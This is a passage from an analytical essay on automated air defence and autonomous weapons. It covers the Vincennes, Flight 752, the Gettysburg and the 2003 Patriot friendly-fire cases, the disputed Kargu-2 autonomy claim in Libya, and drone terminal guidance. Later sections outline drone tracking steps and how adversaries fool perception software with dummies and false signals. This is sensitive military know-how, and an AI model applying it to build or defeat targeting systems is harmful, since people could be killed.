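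Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing height on the large screens and making the IFF equipment follow the selected track. Crowe asked for more work on the displays after he and the defence secretary watched a partial reconstruction of the shooting. They thought a captain should have some way to separate crucial information from the rest. These recommendations fit poorly with the finding that the system performed excellently. Aegis measured the airliner well, but it presented the measurements poorly to a captain who was fighting gunboats and could spare them only a few seconds. Better displays would not have made the air-defence adviser look at his own console, but a large screen showing that the airliner was climbing would have given everyone else in the room a reason to contradict him.

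The crew of the Sides came closer to preventing the shooting. In the Naval Institute's account, their captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was not a threat because it was slow, climbing and sending out no radar signals, and because F-14s had no record of attacking ships. When he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot it down, Carlson reviewed his reasons and still found them good. But he decided that the crew of an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must know something he did not, so he said nothing. His own specialists had worked out that the IFF code belonged to an airliner, but he learned this only after the missiles had hit.

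Carlson had his own radar, so he could have supplied the independent second opinion that the Vincennes lacked. Instead, he deferred to the Vincennes's Aegis system, which he could not see, because of its reputation. This resembles automation bias, except that the Aegis data were correct and the crew of the Vincennes had the facts wrong. Carlson later accepted part of the responsibility for not speaking up.

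### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

A few hours before Flight 752 took off, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air-defence units were expecting retaliation, but Iran had not closed its airspace to airliners. A mobile missile unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at the Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Tehran. The Iranian government denied this for three days, then admitted that its forces had shot the aircraft down by mistake.

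Iran's Civil Aviation Organization published its final report in March 2021. According to the report, the crew had moved the missile unit and failed to realign its radar, so the operator misjudged the airliner's direction and took it for an incoming threat. He could not get a message through to his command centre, and he fired without the permission his orders required.

A compass shows how this could happen. A radar measures the direction of an object relative to the vehicle it is mounted on. To convert this into a compass bearing, the system has to know which way the vehicle is facing. Suppose a missile unit stands west of an airport, and that after a move its system takes the vehicle to be facing 90 degrees further clockwise than it really is. Every object on the screen is then 90 degrees out, as if someone had turned the map around the unit:

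displayed bearing = true bearing + 90°
displayed course = true course + 90°

An airliner takes off and flies west, on a course of 270°. It is due east of the unit, at a bearing of 90°, but the screen shows it due south, at 180°, and flying north, at 360°. The outbound airliner therefore looks like an aircraft arriving from the south, where there is no airport. If the capital lies to the north, the aircraft appears to be heading for it. If the airliner is 20 kilometres from the unit, the screen shows it about 28 kilometres from its true position.

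The misalignment changes where an aircraft seems to have come from and where it seems to be going, which an operator would use to tell a scheduled departure from an attack. It doesn't affect distance, height or speed, since these don't depend on where north is, so an aircraft that appears to be getting closer to the unit really is. If the misalignment was the only fault, the screen still showed an aircraft climbing at an airliner's speed. A cruise missile aimed at Tehran would have had little reason to climb. The operator could also have discovered the error by checking any other aircraft's position against its known route, since they would all have been off by the same angle.

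Iran's explanation is therefore physically possible, but Canada's accident investigator, the Transportation Safety Board, objected that Iran had provided no evidence for it. Fifty-five of the dead were Canadian citizens, and many others had been on their way to Canada. Iran controlled the alignment records, the data from the unit's computer and the recordings of its radio calls, any of which could have supported the explanation. Iran was also investigating its own armed forces, and focusing on one crew's mistake draws attention away from the people who kept the airspace open.

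In June 2021, a forensic team set up by the Canadian government reported that it had found no evidence that the Iranian authorities had planned to shoot down the airliner. It still held them responsible for failures in the command of their air defences and for letting airliners fly through an area where missile crews were on high alert. This finding stands whether or not the radar was misaligned, because the operator could not have misidentified an airliner if the airspace had been closed.

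### The Red Sea, December 2024

Thirty-six years after Flight 655, another American cruiser with Aegis misidentified aircraft, this time the Navy's own. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile reached it and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

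The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks, and so had Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) writes that the Gettysburg deployed with known problems in both systems. But according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on duty that night did not know the IFF was not working.

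That gap in their knowledge mattered because a missing reply is only weak evidence of hostility when IFF works, and no evidence when the equipment is broken. The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on the screen as "unknown" during an attack, when the crew expected only missiles.

Several other checks were weaker than usual. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's air strikes. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer supervising the strike group's response gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile followed the first by about a minute, so only an immediate order could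 have stopped it.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training, too little cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough. The summary does not mention the faulty equipment, but the investigators did, as TWZ's quotations show. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

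The investigators still held the captain responsible. They called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information he had, and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. He handed over command in January 2025, though the Navy has not said whether this was a punishment.

### The limits of a human decision

As with the nuclear false alarms, a rule that a person must decide would have changed nothing in these cases, because people already made the decisions, with a wrong picture of the aircraft. Human judgment still had some value. Rogers let the aircraft come well inside the 20 miles at which he had said he would fire, and Carlson reached the right answer from ordinary facts about height and speed. It's far from clear that a fully automatic weapon would have done better. Aegis held the right data in 1988, but a program set to fire on any unidentified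 aircraft that approached and did not respond to warnings would have shot down Flight 655 too. An automatic launcher outside Tehran would have used the same misaligned bearing, with nothing to indicate the error.

A person at a console needs an independent source of information, a way to know which instruments are failing, and time. How much time he has depends on decisions made long before he sits down. Fogarty observed that naval weapons could reach targets beyond the range at which sensors could evaluate them, and could often react faster than the sensors could. In the week after Flight 655 was shot down, Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, complained that the debate had become stuck on technical details. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* quotes him on the larger question of why the Navy had a billion-dollar cruiser chasing speedboats in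 what he called a lake. Moving the ship would have protected the passengers without anyone having to recognise an airliner in four minutes. Closing the airspace over Tehran would likewise have protected the passengers in 2020.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that no one in the Navy had been negligent, and that no one should face discipline. The Navy gave Rogers a medal at the end of his tour. If Fogarty was right, no one on the American side was to blame for the deaths of 290 people, even though a qualified officer had full control of the weapon.

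## Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. The Patriot's software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on a radar's signal, and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile. The crews acted on these wrong labels much as the Army had trained them to. On the Vincennes in 1988, by contrast, the computers had the correct data and the crew misreported it.

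### How a descending aircraft can look like a missile

According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army manual, the system marks each target as unknown, friendly or hostile, and the battery may engage hostile targets.

Both sides fly aircraft, so identifying an object as an aircraft doesn't show whose it is. A missile diving at the battery is a threat whoever fired it, so identifying an object as a missile is nearly enough to classify it as a threat. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile can therefore make it a target.

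The software recognised hostile missiles by how they moved through the air and by other signs, including the lack of a reply to an IFF signal. An anti-radiation missile descends as it flies towards a radar, and an aircraft landing near that radar may do the same for part of its approach.

The Patriot's computer used stored criteria to decide whether a track matched an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, says these criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. Broader criteria accept more flight paths, so more aircraft fit them by chance. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have missed a weapon that Iraq had acquired in secret, but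 the worldwide criteria ignored what the coalition knew about Iraq's weapons.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. Main had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet.

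The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile instantly killed both men in the aircraft. The inquiry found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, which let the battery fire in self-defence.

Coalition aircraft used two IFF modes that could have prevented this, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's apparently did not. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started, and Williams had checked the switches in flight. Even so, the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any IFF signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The RAF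 had procedures for flying without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

The battery could not use Mode 1 because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might have made the codes harder to get. It also cut the battery off from wider information about the airspace. McCarthy (2013) concludes in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the battery relied on Mode 4 alone to identify aircraft. With a data link, it could also have received identifications from other systems, such as AWACS, the radar aircraft that monitor a whole battle area.

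The missing reply may also have been counted twice. The software had already treated it as one sign of a missile, and the inquiry says that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification. The crew may then have taken the lack of a reply as confirmation of the software's label.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, the US Army psychologist who studied the Patriot shootdowns, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators. The inquiry's figure is better supported, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing. The two figures may also be measured from different moments. The difference matters because the crew might have had time in a minute, but not in ten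 seconds, to make a radio call through the neighbouring battery.

A short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, even without a call. The inquiry believed the software would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and drilled them on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. A crew that waited for a second opinion about a real anti-radiation missile could have lost the radar and their own lives.

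Planners could have kept the Tornado away from the danger. It was flying at the speed and height set for aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem, but the people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles were likely to fly.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be launched until someone made a launcher ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April.

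A Patriot radar showed a false ballistic missile track, which the Army later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who was in charge of the battalion's command post, wanted the batteries to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches to its own seeker as it nears the target, and the seeker found an F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

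The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, CBS News reported in *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. In his last e-mail home, he wrote that avoiding American Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003).

Hawley's earlier report says the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. His more detailed 2017 account suggests a different remedy. Tighter criteria can stop software from mistaking an aircraft for a missile, but they would not have protected White if the software never classified his aircraft at all. In that case, the battery would have needed a radar that could reject the interference, or another sensor to show that there was no missile.

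A person had to act before the Patriot could fire, so the new procedure technically kept a human in control. However, the same order both prepared the launchers and released them, and its effect depended on a setting that the director either did not know about or had forgotten. The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command, which ran the war, decided against any disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

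### Two in 41,000, or two in eleven

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The same two mistakes therefore give two very different rates:

wrongful engagements per sortie = 2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005%
wrongful engagements per engagement = 2 / 11 ≈ 18%

The lower figure is a pilot's risk on each flight, roughly one in 20,000. The higher figure is the share of Patriot engagements aimed at the wrong target. That share alarmed Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre and asked Hawley's team to investigate. Two mistakes are too few for a reliable long-term estimate, since one fewer would have given 10% and one more 25%. But even 10% would have been alarming for a weapon whose users believed it could not confuse an aircraft with a ballistic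 or anti-radiation missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the US defence secretary independent advice, examined the Patriot's performance in the war. It pointed out that about 60 Patriot firing units could each see many friendly aircraft, so possible sightings ran into the millions. If every unit had seen every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings. No unit saw every sortie, but one unit could see the same aircraft several times. On that rough count, the system made fewer than one fatal error per million sightings.

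The nine real missiles were so rare that this was still not good enough. Let e be the chance that a sortie ends in a wrongful engagement. The share of engagements that are correct is then about:

9 / (9 + 41,000 × e)

At the 2003 rate of one in 20,500, the result is 82%. To reach 99%, e would have to fall to about one in 450,000, or one friendly aircraft shot down in eleven campaigns of this size. Testers would have trouble proving a system was this safe, because they would need to run hundreds of thousands of friendly flights past it under realistic conditions.

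Nine of the ten engagements of targets labelled as ballistic missiles were correct. The only engagement of a target labelled as an anti-radiation missile killed Main and Williams. This suggests that the Army had less reason to trust the anti-radiation label than the system's success against ballistic missiles implied, although one case cannot establish an error rate.

### Faults the Army already knew about

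The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships also lacked the links and software to exchange data and match their tracks routinely, though people assumed they did so, and a Patriot battery could therefore be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot's displays, software and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which operators need to trust the machine, but Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

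All three contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Better IFF would have done little to protect White if the software was tracking interference, but shared data might have helped him, because other sensors could have shown that there was no missile, just as working satellites and radars exposed NORAD's false alarms.

In his 2007 report, Hawley concludes that these weaknesses lasted until 2003 because of the way the Army automated the Patriot. Designers automated every task they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training and procedures did not include warnings about it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors but never tested whether they could.

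The Army's belief that the Patriot had done well against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War made matters worse, because its units came to prize quick reactions and unquestioning trust in the system. Training consisted largely of drills that crews could master without judging whether the system had mislabelled a target. The Army also gave key posts to inexperienced soldiers. Its own inquiry into the shootdowns concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

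In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley reports that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic mode's logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error, and there was little else at that height to hit. The Patriot covered lower and more crowded airspace. When it entered service in the 1980s, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode, but this caution faded after 1991, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during the Gulf War.

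Hawley has a stake in this explanation, because he warned about this use of automation in a 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted in it everything that happened in 2003. But the RAF's inquiry and the Defense Science Board both confirm that the Army trained crews to trust the system. It is harder to say how much that trust mattered compared with the broken equipment, because a more sceptical crew in Kuwait would still have had an aircraft that did not respond, no Mode 1 codes, and about a minute to decide.

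### More control for operators

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the battery, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for better identification friend or foe (IFF) and for safe corridors through which aircraft could return. Hawley's team likewise wanted more expert soldiers, rather than the software, to make the final decision.

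The Army made some of these changes. It added checks on decisions to fire, put cases like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Yet when it tested upgraded software and a new battalion command centre a few years later, Hawley saw similar errors, including simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft. He also found that the soldiers in the test had been poorly prepared, so the errors do not prove that the redesign was wrong. But in 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

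Hawley eventually concluded that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect even well-trained people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Vane had described an operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People lose concentration when nothing happens for hours, and they lose skill when a machine does the work. In an emergency, they must first find out what the machine has been doing. Hawley also wrote that a badly trained crew makes such a system fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

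This is a problem for the Board's remedy, but not a decisive one. Hawley's doubts are mainly about people who watch a machine and must occasionally step in. An operator who examines each track and makes each decision stays in practice, but has more to do and less time for each decision. People with direct control of a weapon also make mistakes. Press reports such as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, losses that US Central Command had at first attributed to Kuwaiti air defences.

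The case for automation rests on the Patriot's missile defence in 2003, which the Defense Science Board judged "a substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth was probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused deaths or damage. They were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had. But crews had little time to respond, because the missiles had a short range and the coalition wanted to hit them high in case they carried chemical weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, the batteries did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were expected to land.

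Tighter human control also had drawbacks. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a unit to get permission, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop, which he attributes to luck.

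Hawley accepts that a highly automated mode is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Operators who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed, and people would die because the crews had trusted the machine too little. A heavier attack would also have made the Patriot look far more reliable. If Iraq had fired 500 missiles and the Patriot had engaged them all, more than 99% of its engagements would have been correct, even though it would still have shot down the same two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to require the Patriot to defend against missiles and aircraft at the same time, so crews would probably need automation most when friendly aircraft were also in the sky.

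## Drones that find their own targets in Libya and Ukraine

Unlike a Patriot crew, which sits close enough to its battery to watch what it does, the pilot of a small attack drone may be kilometres away, and jamming can cut the radio link before the drone reaches its target. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on that country, suggested that drones there had attacked soldiers without needing such a link. The claim takes up one paragraph of a 548-page report. Almost three months later, newspapers reported it as possibly the first time robots had hunted people by themselves.

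### One paragraph in a UN report

In early 2020 the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord in Tripoli was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya. On 27 March the government's prime minister announced an offensive. The Panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down supply convoys and Haftar's retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

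The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. STM's current product page, *KARGU*, lists a weight of 7.7 kilograms, a flight time of 30 minutes and a choice of warheads for use against people or armour.

The Panel's use of "or" means that ordinary remotely piloted aircraft could have made some or all of the attacks. The Panel describes what the weapons were programmed to do without a link, but doesn't say that they ever attacked without one. It doesn't identify any particular attack by a Kargu-2, any victim or any date. Press accounts such as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) put the drone's use in March 2020, but that is when the offensive began. In its table of embargo violations, the Panel dates its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May.

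Some readers also thought the report described deaths that it does not mention. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for law students, reprints an article from The Verge that says Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the report, that phrase refers to the loss of Pantsir air-defence systems, mentioned in the previous sentence, though their crews may well have died too.

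The sourcing for the sentence on autonomy is thin. For the passage as a whole, the Panel lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published articles, social media commentary and its own analysis, and a reader can't tell which of these supports that sentence. Aviation Week's *UN* said that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source, but that footnote follows a later sentence, about the jamming of Haftar's drones.

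### The denials

STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the Kargu-2 attacks autonomously. According to The EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia, he said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that the drone had been used in combat in Libya several times, but had flown autonomously only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike. A Turkish defence official, quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, said people also controlled the flight to the target. The sources disagree about navigation, but all say a person ordered the strike.

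It is less clear what the Kargu-2 can do. The title of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* suggests that the drone cannot strike autonomously, while Demir said that Turkey could field that capability if it wanted to. STM had advertised an autonomous mode, and its website said that onboard learning algorithms let the drone respond to targets such as a vehicle or a person. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, a legal analysis, accordingly describes a weapon designed to select human targets by classifying what its camera sees. The current product page says only that navigation is autonomous and that the operator fully performs the strike.

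Experts have read the same evidence differently. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told The Verge that the Panel "heavily implies" the use of machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, said that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that outsiders did not necessarily know whether it had. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, so it is hard to attribute any casualties to one weapon.

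McDonald's reading is safer. To prove the claim, an investigator would need the settings of a particular drone, its flight log or a recording of its radio traffic. As with Flight 752, the side accused of the attack would hold most of those records. Watching the attack would not help much because, as Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

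The Kargu-2 would not have been the first autonomous weapon. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to fly over an area for up to nine hours, detect the radars of air-defence batteries and dive onto them. The Panel's table also lists a Harpy in Libya in April 2020. Kallenborn worries more about the Kargu-2 because it uses images to find targets. He said a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

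### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies use large numbers of small drones that a pilot steers by live video, and both jam the radio signals that carry it. The link is most likely to fail at the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes close to the jammers that protect the target. Terminal guidance is software that steers this last stretch:

1. The pilot sees a target on the video and marks it.
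2. The software stores the appearance of the marked part of the image.
3. In each new frame, it searches near the last position for the closest match.
4. It measures how far the match lies from the drone's line of flight and corrects the course.
5. If the link fails, it repeats the third and fourth steps until impact.

The software only has to find, in each frame, the object it was following in the previous one. This is much easier than recognising a tank in an unfamiliar landscape. But if the marked truck passes behind a barn and a similar truck comes out, the drone may follow the wrong one.

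The crew of a drone that finds its own targets gives it a search area and a category, such as armoured vehicles, instead of marking a specific target. The drone's software examines whatever comes into view and attacks something that fits the category. The American definition counts this drone as autonomous and one with terminal guidance as semi-autonomous. Wood and colleagues also discuss "last mile targeting" separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, because an objection to one type of system may not apply to another.

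A drone that follows a target marked by its pilot and one that finds its own target can use the same camera and processor, and may differ only in a setting. If the link fails before the pilot has marked anything, the drone could turn back, land or start looking for a target, depending on what its programmers chose. STM now offers software that lets a group of Kargus detect and classify objects, divide up the work and rank targets. If the operator does perform every strike, he does so after the software has completed all the earlier steps.

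It is hard to establish how far either army in Ukraine lets drones choose their own targets. Video of a strike looks the same whether a person or the drone chose the target. A captured drone can show that its software was able to recognise vehicles, but not that its crew let it attack them unprompted. Manufacturers gain from advertising autonomy, and armies may want to conceal or exaggerate it. The spread of terminal guidance doesn't show that drones are choosing targets, because a person has picked the target in each of those attacks. But many of the parts a searching drone needs are already in use, and jamming gives both sides a reason to let drones find targets themselves.

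### A confident mistake

Image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures. Training adjusts it to give high scores to patterns that the pictured tanks share, which may include the turret and tracks but also the mud or summer grass around them. The software can miss a tank when snow, smoke, battle damage, a camouflage net or an unusual camera angle removes those patterns. It can also mistake another object for a tank if the object has similar patterns.

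The software's stated confidence is a poor warning of such errors. Many systems calculate a raw score, z, for each category and then convert the scores into percentages:

confidence in category i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all categories j)

Take a program that knows only tanks, trucks and cars, and gives an image the raw scores 4, 1 and 0. Its confidence in "tank" is

e^4 / (e^4 + e^1 + e^0) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 94%

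Now a combine harvester comes into view. Nothing like it was in the program's training examples, but it happens to produce the same three scores, so the program again reports a tank with 94% confidence. The formula divides 100% among the three known categories, so the figure means only that the object resembles a tank much more than it resembles a truck or a car. Designers can add a "none of these" category, but the program has to learn that from examples too, and nobody can photograph everything that might turn up on a battlefield. Demir told TurDef that Turkish forces never attack a target that they cannot determine "100%". That can be a rule for the people who give the orders, but the percentage on a screen can't show that they have met it.

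Kallenborn mentioned a study in which changing a single pixel radically altered a program's conclusion. The result shows that a program can be fragile when someone looks for its weak point, but not how often programs err in ordinary use, which Kallenborn called an open question.

### How a false object leads to an action

A misread image does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. Two specialists separately drew diagrams of how each error could pass from perception to tracking, prediction, planning and control, then reconciled them. Fifteen other experts gave feedback.

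Their diagrams show that later stages can remove errors or make them worse. An object that appears in a single frame usually goes no further, because the tracking software needs to detect it repeatedly. If a second sensor detects nothing, that may outweigh the first sensor's reading. But once tracking has begun, the software fills gaps, so it can turn an intermittent error, which they define as one that appears in fewer than 90% of frames, into a continuous object. Predicting that object's movement can then make it seem to require an immediate response. In one of their examples, a car's sensors report a vehicle that does not exist, too far ahead to matter. The software tracks it, predicts that it will soon be in the way, and brakes hard.

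This improves on testing the camera alone, because even a low error rate may cause harm and a high one may not. However, the diagrams are qualitative and do not give the probability that a whole system will fail. They also need some adjustment for weapons. Most objects that a car detects by mistake are harmless because they are far away or off the road, but an attack drone flies towards what it has detected, so distance does not offer the same protection. The image does get larger and sharper as the drone approaches, so a system that kept checking its first classification could break off the attack if it found an error. Terminal guidance that only matches one frame to the next does not make that check.

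Opponents will also try to cause these errors by making harmless things look like targets, making targets look harmless, or feeding sensors false signals. Armies have used dummy guns and tanks for generations, and a dummy that fools a pilot may fool software too. Software can also fail because of changes a person would hardly notice. Combining sensors helps, but Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK*, another survey of the same type, that neither this nor more intelligent perception fully protects a system from false signals. They add that some attacks that work in a laboratory may be impractical outside it.

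A drone that hits a plywood gun in an empty field wastes a warhead but hurts nobody. Civilians are in more danger when the dummy stands next to a house, or when fighters travel in civilian vans. An army that keeps missing disguised vehicles will be tempted to broaden its definition of a target to include vans, much as the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending Tornado jet.

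### Civilians, the wounded and those who surrender

A tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, but a person's legal protection depends on his actions and condition. Civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting. A soldier who is running away is still a lawful target, but once he clearly surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, attacking him is forbidden as long as he does nothing hostile. Lawyers call such a soldier *hors de combat*, or "out of the fight".

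A single picture shows very little of this. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, or a farmer guarding his animals. A soldier lying still may be wounded, hiding or taking aim. Raised hands are a fairly clear sign of surrender, but people also surrender by dropping their weapons or waving a piece of cloth. Any of these could be hard to make out from above at night on a heat-sensing camera. An observer usually has to watch someone for a while, and know what is going on around him, to judge what he intends. Surrenders are also rare compared with the time soldiers spend walking, driving or taking cover, so developers will have few recordings of them to train on.

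The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explained in a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces that an autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile, a generalised description of a type of target. The ICRC warned that such weapons could harm civilians and soldiers who are no longer fighting. It wants states to rule out using them against people, a proposal that is part of the Geneva negotiations.

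The retreat in Libya would have severely tested a drone's ability to distinguish men who were still fighting from those who had stopped. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya said Haftar's units usually retreated in disarray, under continual attack from the air. In such a retreat, some men will be regrouping to fight, others will have thrown away their weapons, and some will be carrying the wounded. A program that recognises only "person" or "vehicle" can't distinguish between them. A radio seeker of the kind STM is adding to the Kargu can home in on an enemy drone's controller, which is better evidence of fighting than a human outline, but it can't detect whether the man holding the controller has just put up his hands.

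Terminal guidance has the same problem, even though a person chose the target. At the Kargu's cruising speed of 20 metres a second, the last 200 metres take ten seconds. If a soldier drops his rifle in that time, the pilot can turn the drone away only if the link is working. Once jamming has cut the link, Guleryuz's assurance that an operator can cancel at any time no longer holds. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, so this doesn't make terminal guidance worse than older weapons. But jamming removes the chance to surrender that a piloted drone gives soldiers and a shell never did.

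Designers could make a drone break off its attack whenever it detects a possible surrender. A drone doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can wait longer than a frightened soldier. But enemy soldiers would soon learn which gestures stop an attack, and some would use them to fake a surrender. An army losing drones to such tricks would be under pressure to make the software less cautious, which would put people who really were surrendering at greater risk.

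### Whether precision spares civilians

There is a serious humanitarian argument for these weapons. A small warhead that hits one vehicle is less dangerous to people nearby than a barrage aimed at the whole street, and a jammed drone that still reaches its target is less likely to crash somewhere else. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported in 2013 that supporters wanted to judge machines against the people who would otherwise decide, "which is not always a very high standard". He said there might be a duty to use a machine if it obeyed the law better than people do.

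Precision, however, measures only how close a weapon lands to the point where a person or program aimed it, not whether that was the right point. An annex to the Panel's report gives an example from before the offensive. In January 2020 a drone fired a missile at a military college in Tripoli. Investigators from the defence ministry of the Tripoli government, a party to the war, counted 32 dead students and identified the missile as a laser-guided type made for use against armoured vehicles and small ground targets. The guidance system could only direct the missile to where someone had aimed it, whether or not the cadets were lawful targets.

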